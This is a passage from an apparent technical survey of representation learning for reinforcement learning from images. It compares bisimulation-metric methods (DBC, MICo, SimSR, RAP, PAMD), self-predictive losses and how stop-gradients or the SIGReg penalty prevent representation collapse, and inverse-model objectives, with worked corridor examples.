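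Discarding old data would not solve this completely. A policy that explores takes different actions in the same state, so the sampled target can be positive even for an observation paired with itself. The distance between a vector and itself is zero, so the encoder cannot match a positive target. Chen and Pan point out that the loss then drives the representations of similar observations apart.

### The 2020 experiments

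Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine tasks from the Control Suite, with ten training runs each. They compared it with SLAC, which learns by reconstructing images; DeepMDP, which predicts rewards and next representations; and versions of their own agent that replaced the metric loss with a reconstruction or contrastive loss. SLAC generally did best on plain backgrounds. When they added drifting circles, DBC maintained its performance while the other methods began to decline. With natural video behind the robot, DBC did substantially better than the others.

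They also tested whether the encoder would transfer. An agent trained only with the circles still performed well when they replaced the circles with natural video. They also froze the encoder from an agent that had learned to walk and used it to train new agents to stand and to run. Their theory predicts that this will work when the new reward depends on a subset of the factors that determined the old one. It also predicts that an encoder trained for walking will not help a robot pick up objects, because nothing in its training required it to represent objects.

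The driving experiment used CARLA, a simulator with realistic street scenes. The agent had a 300-degree view from five cameras as it drove on a motorway with 20 other vehicles. It earned reward for progress and lost reward for collisions and steering. DBC's final score was 46.8 per cent higher than the next best method's. Its car covered an average of 179 metres per episode, compared with 123 for soft actor-critic without a representation loss and 107 for DeepMDP. But DeepMDP's crashes were less violent, averaging 1,958 newton-seconds against DBC's 2,673. These results come from only three training runs.

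Together, the experiments were good evidence in 2020 that a bisimulation loss helps an agent cope with distracting images. DBC did worse in later comparisons, and it consistently came last among the seven agents in the large 2025 study by Luo and colleagues.

### MICo: comparing random futures

Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, removed both the Wasserstein distance and the transition model. The exact on-policy metric pairs the possible next states of x and y in the cheapest way. MICo, short for "matching under independent couplings", draws the two next states independently and averages over the draws:

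U(x, y) = |r(x) − r(y)| + γ · average of U(x′, y′)

Here r(x) is the policy's average reward in x. Computing U exactly doesn't require solving a transport problem, which reduces the computation by a factor equal to the number of states. An agent can also learn U from experience, using two stored next observations as the draws. Castro and colleagues show that U is the value function of an imaginary agent that is in two states at once and earns the difference between their rewards. Standard algorithms for learning a value function therefore converge to U, provided the rewards depend only on the state.

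The drawback is that a state can be at a positive distance from itself. Castro and colleagues give an example with two states. In state x the agent earns 1, and then a fair coin decides whether it stays in x or moves to y. Once in y it stays there and earns nothing. With a discount of 0.9, the distances are:

- **y and y.** Nothing ever differs, so the distance is 0.
- **x and y.** The rewards differ by 1, and half the time the agent in x stays there, so U(x, y) = 1 + 0.9 · ½ · U(x, y). The solution is 1.82.
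- **x and x.** The rewards agree, but each copy of x tosses its own coin. Both stay with probability ¼, and exactly one leaves with probability ½. So U(x, x) = 0.9 · [¼ · U(x, x) + ½ · 1.82], which gives 1.06.

Under the exact metric, both copies of x can follow the same coin flips, so they never separate and their distance is zero. MICo gives a distance of 1.06, which reflects how unpredictable the future of x is. Castro and colleagues use the term "diffuse metric" for a distance like this, which can be nonzero between a state and itself.

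Ordinary distances between vectors cannot represent a positive self-distance, so MICo uses a different formula:

U(x, y) ≈ (‖φ(x)‖² + ‖φ(y)‖²)/2 + β · θ

where φ(x) is the representation of x, θ is the angle between the two vectors, and β is 0.1. An observation makes an angle of zero with itself, which leaves only its squared length. The length thus stores the self-distance, and the angle stores what remains after subtracting half of each self-distance. In the example, the remainder for x and y is 1.82 − 0.53 = 1.29. This is less than the difference in value between the two states, 1.82, so the value bound holds for U but not for the angular part. In randomly generated decision processes, Castro and colleagues found that the angular part did exceed the difference in value on average.

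The formula has the opposite problem when nothing is random. Under "always go right", every cell of the corridor has a self-distance of zero, so every representation should have length zero. The angle can then add at most 0.1 · π, or about 0.31, but the distance between cells 0 and 5 is 4.10. No set of vectors can match all these targets, so the encoder can only learn a compromise between them.

MICo nevertheless worked well in practice. Castro and colleagues added it to five agents that learn Atari games and tested each on all 60 games with five runs, and all five agents improved. On 12 image-based Control Suite tasks, adding MICo to soft actor-critic gave the best result. Replacing DBC's metric loss with MICo's raised DBC only to the level of plain soft actor-critic, which implies that the original loss had been hurting its performance. These tasks had plain backgrounds, so although the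 experiments show that MICo can speed up learning, they don't test whether it removes distractors.

### SimSR: measuring the angle only

In *SimSR*, Zang, Li and Wang (2022) object to the mixed norms in DBC and the positive self-distances in MICo. Their method scales every representation to length 1 and uses the cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between two representations. This distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at a right angle and 2 for opposite vectors. Both sides of the loss use it, and every observation is at distance 0 from itself.

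In the basic version, a slowly updated copy of the encoder turns two stored next observations into representations, and the target compares them. The main version instead samples the next representations from an ensemble of Gaussian transition models, choosing one model at random each time. Zang and colleagues found that the main version usually learned faster, and that a single transition model could also perform well, but less consistently.

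They prove that their recursion has the same solution as MICo's. The two recursions do have the same form, but cosine distance cannot always represent the solution. In the coin example, the solution puts x at distance 1.06 from itself, whereas the cosine distance from x to itself is always zero. The encoder can therefore only approximate the solution when the future is random. Cosine distance also cannot exceed 2, and the largest distance in the corridor is 4.10.

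On five tasks with plain backgrounds, SimSR beat the other image-based methods by a wide margin on three and was competitive on the other two. On two tasks with natural video backgrounds, it outperformed DBC, MICo and CURL, a contrastive method that uses randomly altered copies of images. When Zang and colleagues stopped scaling the representations to length 1, the agent no longer reached an acceptable score. The method therefore needs this scaling, but the test cannot separate the scaling's effect on the distance from its effect on the policy and critic, which take the same vectors as input.

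### RAP: correcting the reward gap

Chen and Pan's method, RAP, addresses an error that DBC, MICo and SimSR share. The on-policy metric uses the gap between two states' average rewards, but the training losses average the absolute differences between sampled rewards. This can overestimate the gap but not underestimate it.

If the policy is equally likely to earn 0 or 1 in each of two states, the true gap is zero but the sampled gap averages ½. Chen and Pan remove this excess with an identity for independent draws:

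(difference in average rewards)² = average of (rᵢ − rⱼ)² − Var(rᵢ) − Var(rⱼ)

In the example, the right-hand side is ½ − ¼ − ¼ = 0, the correct value. RAP estimates the two variances by training another network to predict the mean and variance of the reward from an observation. It also rearranges the equation to avoid taking the square root of a noisy estimate. The loss makes (d − γd′)² match the corrected squared gap, where d is the distance between the two current representations and d′ is the distance between the predicted next ones.

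The metric requires d to exceed γd′ by the reward gap, but because the loss squares the difference between d and γd′, it is just as low when d falls short by the same amount. The variance estimates also come from the replay buffer, so they describe a mixture of old and current policies.

RAP also compares the average next states for each action instead of sampling them. This removes some noise but can lose information. Suppose the reward is in cell 2 and the representation is the cell number. An agent that is equally likely to land in cell 1 or cell 3 has an average next representation of 2, the same as an agent that is certain to land in cell 2 and reach the reward.

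Chen and Pan measure the distance between representations with a version of MICo's formula. When trained and tested on different stretches of video, RAP beat DBC and MICo on all four Control Suite tasks. The clearest result came from Robosuite, a robot-arm simulator, where colours, lighting and camera positions changed every episode. On a door-opening task, RAP scored 102, while the next best method, the image-augmentation agent DrQ, scored 15 and DBC scored 3. In the driving simulator, RAP only matched DrQ. RAP changes the reward term, the treatment of the future and the distance together, so we cannot tell from these scores how much the corrected reward gap contributed.

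### The design choices side by side

The published code often differs from the equations in the papers. Luo and colleagues examined the code of all four methods, and the table follows their account. "Layer normalization" shifts and rescales the numbers in each representation to have mean 0 and variance 1.

| | DBC | MICo | SimSR | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | Huber distance | Absolute difference | Absolute difference | Squared difference, corrected for variance |
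| Source of next states | Transition model | Stored next observations | Ensemble of transition models | Transition model |
| Comparison of next states | 2-Wasserstein formula | Independent samples | Independent samples | 2-Wasserstein formula |
| Distance between representations | Huber distance | Squared lengths plus angle | Cosine distance | Squared lengths plus angle |
| Penalty on the error | Squared | Huber | Huber | Huber |
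| Other losses on the encoder, besides the critic's | Reward prediction and self-prediction | None | Self-prediction | Reward prediction and self-prediction |
| Scaling of representations from images | Layer normalization | Layer normalization | Length 1 | Layer normalization |

As its paper describes it, RAP compares only the predicted means of the next representations, but Luo and colleagues report that its code handles next states the same way as DBC's. No two methods in the table differ in just one row, so a higher score for one is weak evidence for any particular choice. Some of these choices have little to do with bisimulation. For example, Castro and colleagues switched to the Huber penalty because they found that, with a squared penalty, the largest distances dominated training and made MICo worse.

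Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed the target by learning the weight between present and future differences. *State Chrono Representation for Enhancing Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also changes the target, adding states further in the future and the rewards accumulated on the way to them.

### PAMD: learning the distance too

DBC, MICo, SimSR and RAP all fix the formula for the distance between representations in advance. Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, learn part of the formula along with the encoder. The name stands for "pairwise adaptive Mahalanobis distance", and a Mahalanobis distance is a Euclidean distance that gives some directions more weight than others. For two representations z and z′, it has the form

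d(z, z′) = √((z − z′)ᵀ G (z − z′))

where G is a square matrix of weights. If G is the identity matrix, this is ordinary Euclidean distance. In PAMD, a small network looks at both representations and produces a different G for each pair, so a direction can count heavily in one part of the space and hardly at all in another.

Roh and colleagues build G in stages because a matrix taken directly from the network could give negative or meaningless distances. Each representation has 50 numbers, so the network outputs 1,275 numbers to fill the lower triangle of a 50-by-50 matrix L. Multiplying L by its transpose gives a matrix that never yields a negative squared distance. Adding the matrix for the pair in reverse order makes the distance from z to z′ equal the distance from z′ to z, and adding a small multiple of the identity gives every direction a nonzero weight. Finally, they divide by the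 trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, so that the weights add up to almost exactly 1.

The last step stops the network from fitting the target by scaling all distances up or down. When Roh and colleagues left it out, scores fell on both tasks they tried. Because the weights add up to 1, the learned distance cannot exceed the Euclidean one, apart from a tiny constant added for numerical stability. The exact metrics satisfy the triangle inequality, but Roh and colleagues do not claim that the learned distance does. They argue that the value bounds still hold because PAMD leaves the definition of the target distance unchanged. The bounds do hold for the exact target, but this does not guarantee that the learned distance comes close to it.

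They put PAMD into two kinds of agent, keeping the rest of each agent the same. DBC's 2-Wasserstein formula works only with Euclidean distance, so they switched to a version of DBC whose transition model predicts a single next representation, and used it as the baseline. The table gives average scores over five training runs on plain backgrounds.

| Task | Environment steps | Original DBC | Deterministic DBC | Deterministic DBC with PAMD |
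|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 200,000 | 696 | 710 | 818 |
| Cheetah run | 1,000,000 | 310 | 350 | 524 |
| Finger spin | 150,000 | 577 | 630 | 860 |
| Hopper hop | 2,000,000 | 67 | 33 | 181 |

PAMD improved the score on every task. On hopper hop, the deterministic baseline scored lower than the original DBC, so the rise from 33 to 181 somewhat overstates the gain over the original DBC.

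The second kind of agent uses the independent sampling of MICo and SimSR. With PAMD it scored 878 on cheetah run, compared with 778 for SimSR and 347 for MICo. On hopper hop the three scores were 250, 220 and 78. PAMD improves less on SimSR than on DBC, which suggests that DBC's original distance was a particularly poor choice.

Roh and colleagues also tested two simpler versions on cheetah run. One learned a single weight for each of the 50 numbers and used the same weights for all pairs. The other learned separate weights for each pair but did not let the numbers interact. Neither matched the full method in either kind of agent, so the gain depends on more than rescaling the individual numbers.

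### Fitting the target without improving the encoder

A flexible distance creates a new risk, because the policy uses the representation but not the learned distance. If the distance network can match the target by itself, the metric loss provides little training signal to the encoder.

Roh and colleagues tested this with an ordinary network that takes two representations and can output any number as their distance. It had about as many parameters as PAMD's network but none of its structure. They trained a SimSR agent to make a two-legged robot walk and saved its replay buffer. Then they trained each kind of distance on the saved data, once with the encoder frozen and once with it free to change.

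With the encoder frozen, the unconstrained network quickly reduced the error, while PAMD's error fell only a little and levelled off well above zero. When the encoder could change, PAMD's error kept falling and ended close to the unconstrained network's. PAMD can therefore fit the target, but mostly by changing the representations. In a separate experiment with full agents on the same task, the score dropped substantially with the unconstrained network but stayed high with PAMD.

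This is good evidence that an encoder can reach a low metric loss without learning anything. Zhang and colleagues saw a hint of the same problem in 2020, when they compared DBC with an earlier design by Castro that also passes the representations through a separate distance network. The agent using Castro's design learned to control the robot, but more slowly than DBC.

The test covers only one task, on a plain background, and PAMD still leaves some room for the same evasion. Suppose a corridor encoder outputs two numbers, the cell and the video frame's position in its loop, scaled from 0 to 1. If the matrix gives the cell a weight of 0.999 and the frame position a weight of 0.001, any two pictures of the same cell are within about 0.03 of each other. The metric loss would be nearly satisfied, but the policy would still receive the frame position.

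The one experiment with distractors doesn't settle whether this happens. Roh and colleagues put natural video with shifted colours behind the cheetah, and deterministic DBC lost more of its score than the version with PAMD did. They measured only the score, so the encoder may have dropped the video or the policy may have learned to ignore it.

It is also unknown how PAMD compares with the strongest recent agents. Roh and colleagues list published scores for several of them but warn that the training procedures differ. By those scores, the independent-sampling version is competitive. It beats TACO, a contrastive method, by 878 to 821 on cheetah run and trails it by 250 to 261 on hopper hop. DBC with PAMD does worse. It scores 524 on cheetah run, well below DrQ-v2's 691, and takes twice as many steps to reach 181 on hopper hop as DrQ-v2 takes to reach 189.

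Roh and colleagues leave tests on robot manipulation for future work, along with a comparison under matched conditions with three recent agents, TACO, MLR and DrM. They did not compare PAMD with RAP, the other method in this family that changes several parts of DBC at once. At the usual representation size, the extra computation is about 1.4 per cent of what the image encoder needs, but it grows quickly with longer representations. Increasing the length from 50 to 200 numbers raised training time by 36 per cent for DBC with PAMD and by 8 per cent for the independent-sampling version.

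## Predicting the representation's own next value

A metric loss compares pairs of observations and needs an estimate of how far apart each pair should be. A second family of methods avoids distances by training the encoder so that the current representation and action predict the next reward and the next representation. If both predictions are exact, the encoder groups states in the way bisimulation requires.

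### Two conditions instead of a distance

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, set out the two conditions. For an encoder φ there must be a reward function R̄ and a transition function P̄, both defined on representations, such that for every observation s and action a:

average reward after s and a = R̄(φ(s), a)

P(z′ | s, a) = P̄(z′ | φ(s), a) for every next representation z′

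The first condition is reward prediction and the second is self-prediction. They match the two requirements in the definition of a bisimulation relation if we group all observations with the same representation into one block. The first condition implies that two observations in a block earn the same reward for each action. The second implies that they have the same probability of leading to each block, because each block corresponds to one value of z′.

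The two prediction conditions do not require the coarsest such grouping. In the corridor, an encoder that outputs only the cell meets them, but so does one that outputs both the cell and the video frame. A metric loss would push the representations of two pictures of the same cell together, but neither prediction condition does. Exact prediction therefore rules out false merging, but removing the background depends on something else, such as a representation too small to hold it.

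### What DeepMDP guarantees

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, turned the two conditions into training losses:

L_R = |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P = W(distribution of the next representation, P̄(· | φ(s), a))

where W is the Wasserstein distance. They proved that small losses limit the bisimulation distance. In units where rewards are unscaled, the result is

d(s, t) ≤ A · ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖ + 2(L_R + γ · A · L_P)/(1 − γ), with A = K_R/(1 − γK_P)

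Here d is the full bisimulation metric, and L_R and L_P are the largest losses over all states and actions. K_R is the most that the predicted reward can change per unit of distance between representations, and K_P is the same limit for the predicted next representation. If both losses are zero, two observations with the same representation are bisimilar.

For an encoder that outputs the corridor cell number, K_R and K_P are both 1, so A is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The distance between cells 4 and 5 is then bounded by 10, and their true distance is 5.26. For a constant encoder, the best prediction of the reward is ½, which is wrong by ½ everywhere. The bound becomes 2 · 0.5/0.1 = 10, which is uninformative because it is the largest distance possible in the corridor.

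The theorem requires K_P to be below 1/γ. With a discount of 0.99, one step may increase the distance between two representations by only about 1 per cent, an assumption Gelada and colleagues call relatively strong. The theorem also uses worst-case losses, whereas training minimises average losses over stored data. In the experiments, Gelada and colleagues treated the environment as deterministic, which reduces L_P to the distance between the predicted and actual next representations, and added a penalty to keep K_R and K_P small.

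They tested what representation the losses produce in a small world where an agent earns reward for running clockwise round a ring-shaped track. The encoder received 32-by-32 greyscale images and output two numbers, which came to match the agent's position. When the world contained four identical tracks, the encoder mapped matching positions on all four to nearly the same place. So training can merge bisimilar states even though the losses do not require it, at least when the representation has limited capacity.

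### The same conditions behind many methods

An agent does not even need a reward predictor if its critic is exact. Ni and colleagues prove that an encoder which supports the optimal Q and satisfies self-prediction also satisfies reward prediction, because the reward can be recovered by subtraction:

R̄(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ · average of the best Q at z′

In the corridor, a step right from cell 4 has value 9 and leads to cell 5, which has value 10, so the reward is 9 − 0.9 · 10 = 0. In cell 5, the same calculation gives 10 − 9 = 1. The critic and the prediction of the next representation also correct each other. An exact critic alone would allow two states to be merged if one gives a reward of 0.9 now and the other gives a reward of 1 a step later. But their successors have different values, so the critic keeps the successors apart, and the merged state could not predict its own successor.

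With this result, Ni and colleagues sort earlier methods by the conditions their ideal encoders would satisfy. About a dozen target the same kind of representation, although their inventors started from bisimulation, planning, variational inference or self-supervised learning. The methods differ mainly in how they measure prediction error and whether they also predict rewards. The list includes DBC but not MICo, because MICo has no self-prediction loss.

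The agreement holds for ideal encoders, which training may not find. Many of these methods also use a squared error, which trains the model to predict only the average next representation, so they can lose the same information that RAP can lose by comparing averages.

### How a stop-gradient can prevent collapse

Self-prediction alone still has a trivial solution, a constant encoder that gives every observation the same representation. Reward prediction rules this out only where rewards differ, and even then the constant solution can slow training. Gelada and colleagues found that their encoder tended to reach an all-zero representation early in training because this immediately makes the self-prediction loss, L_P, zero. The encoder escaped when the improvement in reward prediction outweighed the increase in L_P. This took a few thousand updates on the ring-shaped track, but they often found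 it much harder on Atari games.

Most agents now put a stop-gradient on the target. This changes the path that training takes but does not remove the trivial solution. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves, for a model of images, that a constant encoder still achieves the lowest possible loss with the stop-gradient in place.

In the simplest case, the representation is a single number z and the predictor multiplies it by p to predict the next value z′, so the error is the average of (pz − z′)².

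1. Without a stop-gradient, halving every representation halves both pz and z′, which cuts the error to a quarter. Shrinking always pays, all the way to zero.
2. With a stop-gradient, z′ stays fixed during the update, and the encoder can only reduce the error by changing pz.
3. If the predictor has already found the best p, scaling every z up or down by the same small amount brings no gain, since a change in p would have had the same effect. The update therefore contains no overall shrinking.
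4. The update can still raise some representations relative to others. The agent then recomputes the targets with the new encoder, finds the best p again and repeats.

Step 3 fails if the predictor lags behind. When p is too large, for example, the encoder shrinks its outputs to compensate.

Ni and colleagues give a second reason for using a stop-gradient in stochastic environments. The expected squared error is the sum of the predictor's squared error in predicting the mean next representation and the variance of that representation. Without a stop-gradient, the encoder can reduce the variance by discarding unpredictable information, whether or not it matters. The stop-gradient prevents this by treating the variance as a constant during the update.

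Some agents instead take the target from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. In *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020) used a copy whose weights are a moving average of the encoder's past weights, and predicted several steps ahead. No gradient passes through the copy, so the same argument applies. The targets also change slowly, which gives the predictor more time to fit them.

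### What the linear analysis proves

In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) made this argument exact for representations of any length. Their model has a finite number of states, a fixed policy, no rewards and a linear predictor. The encoder is a table Φ with one row per state and one column per output. They assume the predictor matrix M is always optimal and the encoder changes continuously, as if the learning rate were infinitely small.

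Let E be the gradient of the error with respect to the predictions ΦM. An optimal predictor satisfies ΦᵀE = 0. The stop-gradient update moves the encoder at the rate −EMᵀ. Multiplying this by Φᵀ gives −ΦᵀEMᵀ = 0, so

d(ΦᵀΦ)/dt = 0

The entries of ΦᵀΦ are the squared lengths of the columns and the overlaps between them. None of these can change, so outputs that start different cannot become copies of one another, and no output can shrink to zero. Tang and colleagues confirmed on 100 randomly generated decision processes that two outputs stayed nearly at right angles when training used a stop-gradient and a predictor without added noise. When the researchers removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor, the outputs began to align. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a solvable model of classification, where a stop-gradient allows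 the classes to stay apart.

The theorem permits an output that has the same non-zero value in every state, because Tang and colleagues do not subtract the mean from each column and such an output therefore has a positive length. Total collapse is thus possible with a single output, but not with two or more that start out independent, since at most one of them can end up constant.

A second theorem describes what the encoder learns. It also assumes that the columns of Φ start at right angles with length 1, that all states are equally likely, and that moving from s to t is as likely as moving from t to s. Training then never lowers the sum of the squared entries of M. This sum is largest when the outputs span the eigenvectors of the transition matrix with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. An eigenvector here assigns each state a value whose average one step later is the same multiple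 λ, the eigenvalue, of its present value.

An agent wandering at random in the corridor meets these conditions. The constant pattern has the largest eigenvalue, λ = 1. Two patterns tie for the next largest in absolute value. One falls steadily from 0.97 in cell 0 to −0.97 in cell 5, with λ = 0.87, and the other changes sign from cell to cell, with λ = −0.87. So a two-output encoder may use one output for a constant and the other to record roughly where the agent is.

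Several things lie outside the analysis:

- **A poor start.** If ΦᵀΦ never changes, a bad initial value is permanent. Two outputs that begin as copies remain copies. In the model every state has its own row, which can start anywhere, but a convolutional encoder gives nearly identical vectors to two pictures that differ only in one small figure.
- **Dimensional collapse in real training.** Tang and colleagues found that representations partly collapsed once the learning rate was finite, though they still captured some of the structure of the transitions.
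- **Convergence.** Training can stop short of the best eigenvectors. In one example, the agent switches between two states with probability 0.9 and the encoder has one output. The best pattern by their measure is (1, 1), which cannot tell the states apart. Starting near (1, −1), the encoder ends up there and scores 0.64 instead of 1. (The paper names a different end point, but there the score would be 0, and their theorem does not allow it to fall.)
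- **Rewards and a changing policy.** In an agent, the critic's loss also updates the encoder, and the policy changes the data.

Ni and colleagues extended the first theorem to predictors that take the action as input, encoders that take a history, and slowly updated targets, but kept the linear model. They then trained agents with nonlinear networks and measured the rank of the representations, which is the number of independent directions in a batch. On four simulated-robot tasks with positions and velocities as input, the encoder started with the full rank of 50. Without a stop-gradient, the rank fell sharply and scores dropped. The rank fell less with a stop-gradient. On 20 grid-world tasks, only slowly updated targets preserved the rank, and the linear theory does not predict this difference from a plain stop-gradient.

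### When self-prediction helps

The same experiments compared self-prediction with the standard reinforcement learning loss alone and with an added loss for predicting the next observation. On the robot tasks, self-prediction clearly beat the standard loss except on the humanoid. Ni and colleagues then added between 16 and 256 random numbers to each observation. Scores fell much faster with observation prediction than with self-prediction, presumably because observation prediction also trains the encoder to predict the random numbers, which is impossible. But the standard loss did worst, although it doesn't train the encoder to predict the noise. Every method struggled on a four-legged robot once there were 128 random numbers.

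The ranking was reversed in the grid worlds, which have clean observations and sparse rewards. Observation prediction beat self-prediction, which beat the standard loss. When an agent rarely sees a reward, the observation gives the encoder a more reliable target than the encoder's own output. None of these experiments used images, and random numbers redrawn at every step are the easiest distractors for self-prediction to discard.

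Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, analysed both losses in a linear model with distractions. They concluded that self-prediction helps more when added to a value-learning loss, but that reconstructing observations can give more useful features when it is the only loss. They found the same pattern in tests with nonlinear networks. This fits the theory above, in which an exact critic supplies the reward information that self-prediction lacks.

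Later results are mixed. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that self-prediction was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) used it in agents that discard each observation after a single update, and these agents outperformed earlier ones of the same kind on Atari and two other benchmarks. In *R2R2* (2026), adding self-prediction to a strong agent that makes 20 updates per environment step raised its score above the previous best. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal et al., 2024) compared predictors with and without the action as an input. The two versions performed similarly on many tasks, and which was better on the others depended on the task.

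### A penalty in place of the stop-gradient

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) use self-prediction without reward. Collapse is a greater risk for them because no critic constrains the representation. Recent versions prevent it by specifying how representations should be distributed.

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, introduced such a penalty for still images, called SIGReg. It pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. Testing this directly is hard when the vectors are long, so SIGReg projects a batch of representations onto many random directions and tests each set of projections h separately. Up to a constant factor, the test is

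T(h) = ∫ w(t) · |average of e^(ith) − e^(−t²/2)|² dt

The average of e^(ith) over the batch, taken for all t, fully describes the distribution of the projections. The second term is the value of this average for a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and w(t) is a weight. SIGReg is the average of T over the directions. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, if the projections are Gaussian in every direction, the whole distribution is Gaussian.

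A constant encoder fails the test because all its projections onto a given direction are the same number. The penalty also detects dimensional collapse. For example, if two outputs are always equal, projecting onto the direction that subtracts one from the other gives zero for every observation. On the ImageNet-1k recognition benchmark, a linear classifier using LeJEPA's representations reached 77.1 and 78.5 per cent accuracy with two large encoders, and training stayed smooth in a model with 1.8 billion parameters.

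Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, brought the penalty to control from pixels. Their loss has two terms:

‖predicted next representation − actual next representation‖² + λ · SIGReg

with λ = 0.1 and 1,024 random directions. There is no stop-gradient and no slow copy, so gradients flow through both the prediction and the target. The model has 15 million parameters and learns from recorded images and actions. To act, it encodes a picture of the goal and searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted final representation lies close to it.

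Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with PLDM, an earlier JEPA with seven loss terms, and DINO-WM, which avoids collapse by freezing an encoder trained on about 124 million images. LeWorldModel outperformed both at pushing a block into position, where its success rate was 18 per cent higher than PLDM's, and at reaching with a two-jointed arm. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube with a robot arm. LeWorldModel planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

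It lost to both on the simplest task, moving a dot between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that the penalty caused this, because it pushes the representation toward a Gaussian spread over 192 dimensions and the scene has few independent features. The corridor would be harder still, because a cell number takes only six values. When the task supplies too little variation, the encoder can make up the difference by encoding the background, if there is one. None of the four tasks included added distractors, so the results do not show whether this happens.

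### The pull of slow features

Three years before SIGReg, *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) described a way to satisfy a JEPA's loss without learning the task. Suppose the background is random noise that stays fixed during each video but differs between videos. An encoder can copy some of the noise pixels and ignore everything else. Its output stays constant within each video, so it can be predicted perfectly. Because the noise differs between videos and its pixels are independent, the encoder also satisfies penalties that require each output to vary and different outputs to be uncorrelated. The same encoder can satisfy a contrastive loss too.

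They tested this with a million 17-step videos of a moving dot, placed over either random noise or photographs. After training, they used a linear layer to read the dot's position from the representation. When the background changed at every frame, the JEPAs matched or beat an encoder trained to reconstruct images. When the background stayed fixed, the JEPAs failed, while reconstruction still worked unless the background was very bright. A second dot that never moved caused a similar drop.

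Tang and colleagues' second theorem predicts this split. Suppose each corridor episode has one of 100 still pictures behind it and the agent wanders at random. Any pattern that depends only on the picture has λ = 1, because the picture never changes, while the best pattern over cells has λ = 0.87. There are 100 independent picture patterns, so an encoder with 50 outputs that maximises Tang and colleagues' measure contains nothing about the cell. If a new picture appears at random at every step, every non-constant pattern that depends only on the picture has λ = 0, and the encoder keeps the cell. With still pictures, a predictor that sees the action can predict both the cell and the picture perfectly, so neither has an advantage.

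Even with the Gaussian penalty, an encoder that copies the fixed noise minimizes both terms of LeWorldModel's loss if that noise is itself Gaussian with variance 1. Sobal and colleagues expect the same problem with dashboard cameras, where a model might track the easily predicted clouds instead of the traffic.

*Predictive Closure* (Levy, 2026) shows that these models need not drop a feature just because it is unpredictable. They can keep the colour of a traffic light, for example, because it helps predict whether the cars will stop. In controlled experiments, unpredictable features became better represented when they helped predict others. The same effect would also preserve features irrelevant to the task, such as a ripple on a pond that helps predict how the ducks move. In Sobal and colleagues' tests, an encoder trained to identify the agent's action located the dot against every background.

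## Inverse models and contrastive learning without rewards

The encoder that Sobal and colleagues trained to identify the agent's actions belongs to a third family of methods, which train on the agent's actions and the order of events.

The case for these methods is strongest in the corridor before the agent has found cell 5, when neither a metric loss nor a self-prediction loss penalises collapse. But from the first step, the agent knows which action it took and which observation followed which, and a collapsed encoder cannot predict these labels. The agent also doesn't need a forward model. Allen and colleagues point out that learning an accurate one usually requires assuming deterministic, linear or Gaussian dynamics, whereas predicting an action is an ordinary prediction task with a short answer. An encoder trained without rewards can also serve later tasks with different rewards.

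### Guessing the action

An inverse model takes the representations z and z′ of two consecutive observations and gives a probability f(a | z, z′) to each action. Its training loss is

L_inv = average of −log f(a | z, z′)

where a is the action the agent actually took. The loss trains the inverse model and the encoder together. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues made the idea popular in 2017 with an agent that explored out of curiosity, and Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong later added an inverse model to DBC.

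With a constant encoder, the inverse model receives the same input every time, so its best prediction is how often the agent takes each action. If the agent in the corridor goes left and right equally often, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. An encoder that outputs the cell number reduces the loss to 0, because only one action could have caused each transition. Going from cell 3 to cell 4 means the agent went right, and staying in cell 0 means it walked left into the wall.

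This works only if the actions vary. If the agent always goes right, guessing "right" is always correct, so the constant encoder gets a perfect score. Allen and colleagues note the same problem with any fixed, deterministic policy that acts on the representation, since z alone then determines the action. They expect the loss to help most early in training, while the agent still acts fairly randomly.

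The inverse loss is the same whether the encoder outputs only the cell or also the frame of the video behind the corridor, because the cell alone is enough to predict every action.

### Counting modulo 3

An inverse model can predict every action correctly even when the encoder has merged cells that lead to different places. Suppose the encoder outputs the remainder when the cell number is divided by 3. Cells 0 and 3 then share a representation, as do cells 1 and 4, and cells 2 and 5. The table shows which action explains each change in the remainder.

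| From | To 0 | To 1 | To 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cells 0 and 3) | left, into the wall | right | left |
| 1 (cells 1 and 4) | left | never happens | right |
| 2 (cells 2 and 5) | right | left | right, into the wall |

Each entry contains at most one action, so the inverse loss is zero. But the encoder has merged cells 0 and 3, even though a step left from cell 0 leaves the agent in place and a step left from cell 3 takes it to cell 2. It has also merged cell 5, which holds the reward, with the unrewarded cell 2.

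The representation is not Markov. When a randomly wandering agent is at remainder 0, a step left keeps it there half the time. If its previous step was also left and did not move it, it must be in cell 0, and another step left will keep it there.

Efroni and colleagues identified the general reason. A one-step inverse model has to distinguish two destinations only if the agent can reach both in one step from the same starting point. The agent enters cell 0 from cells 0 and 1, and cell 3 from cells 2 and 4. These starting points don't overlap, so the model never has to distinguish cells 0 and 3 as destinations. Efroni and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the dynamics and the starting state are deterministic.

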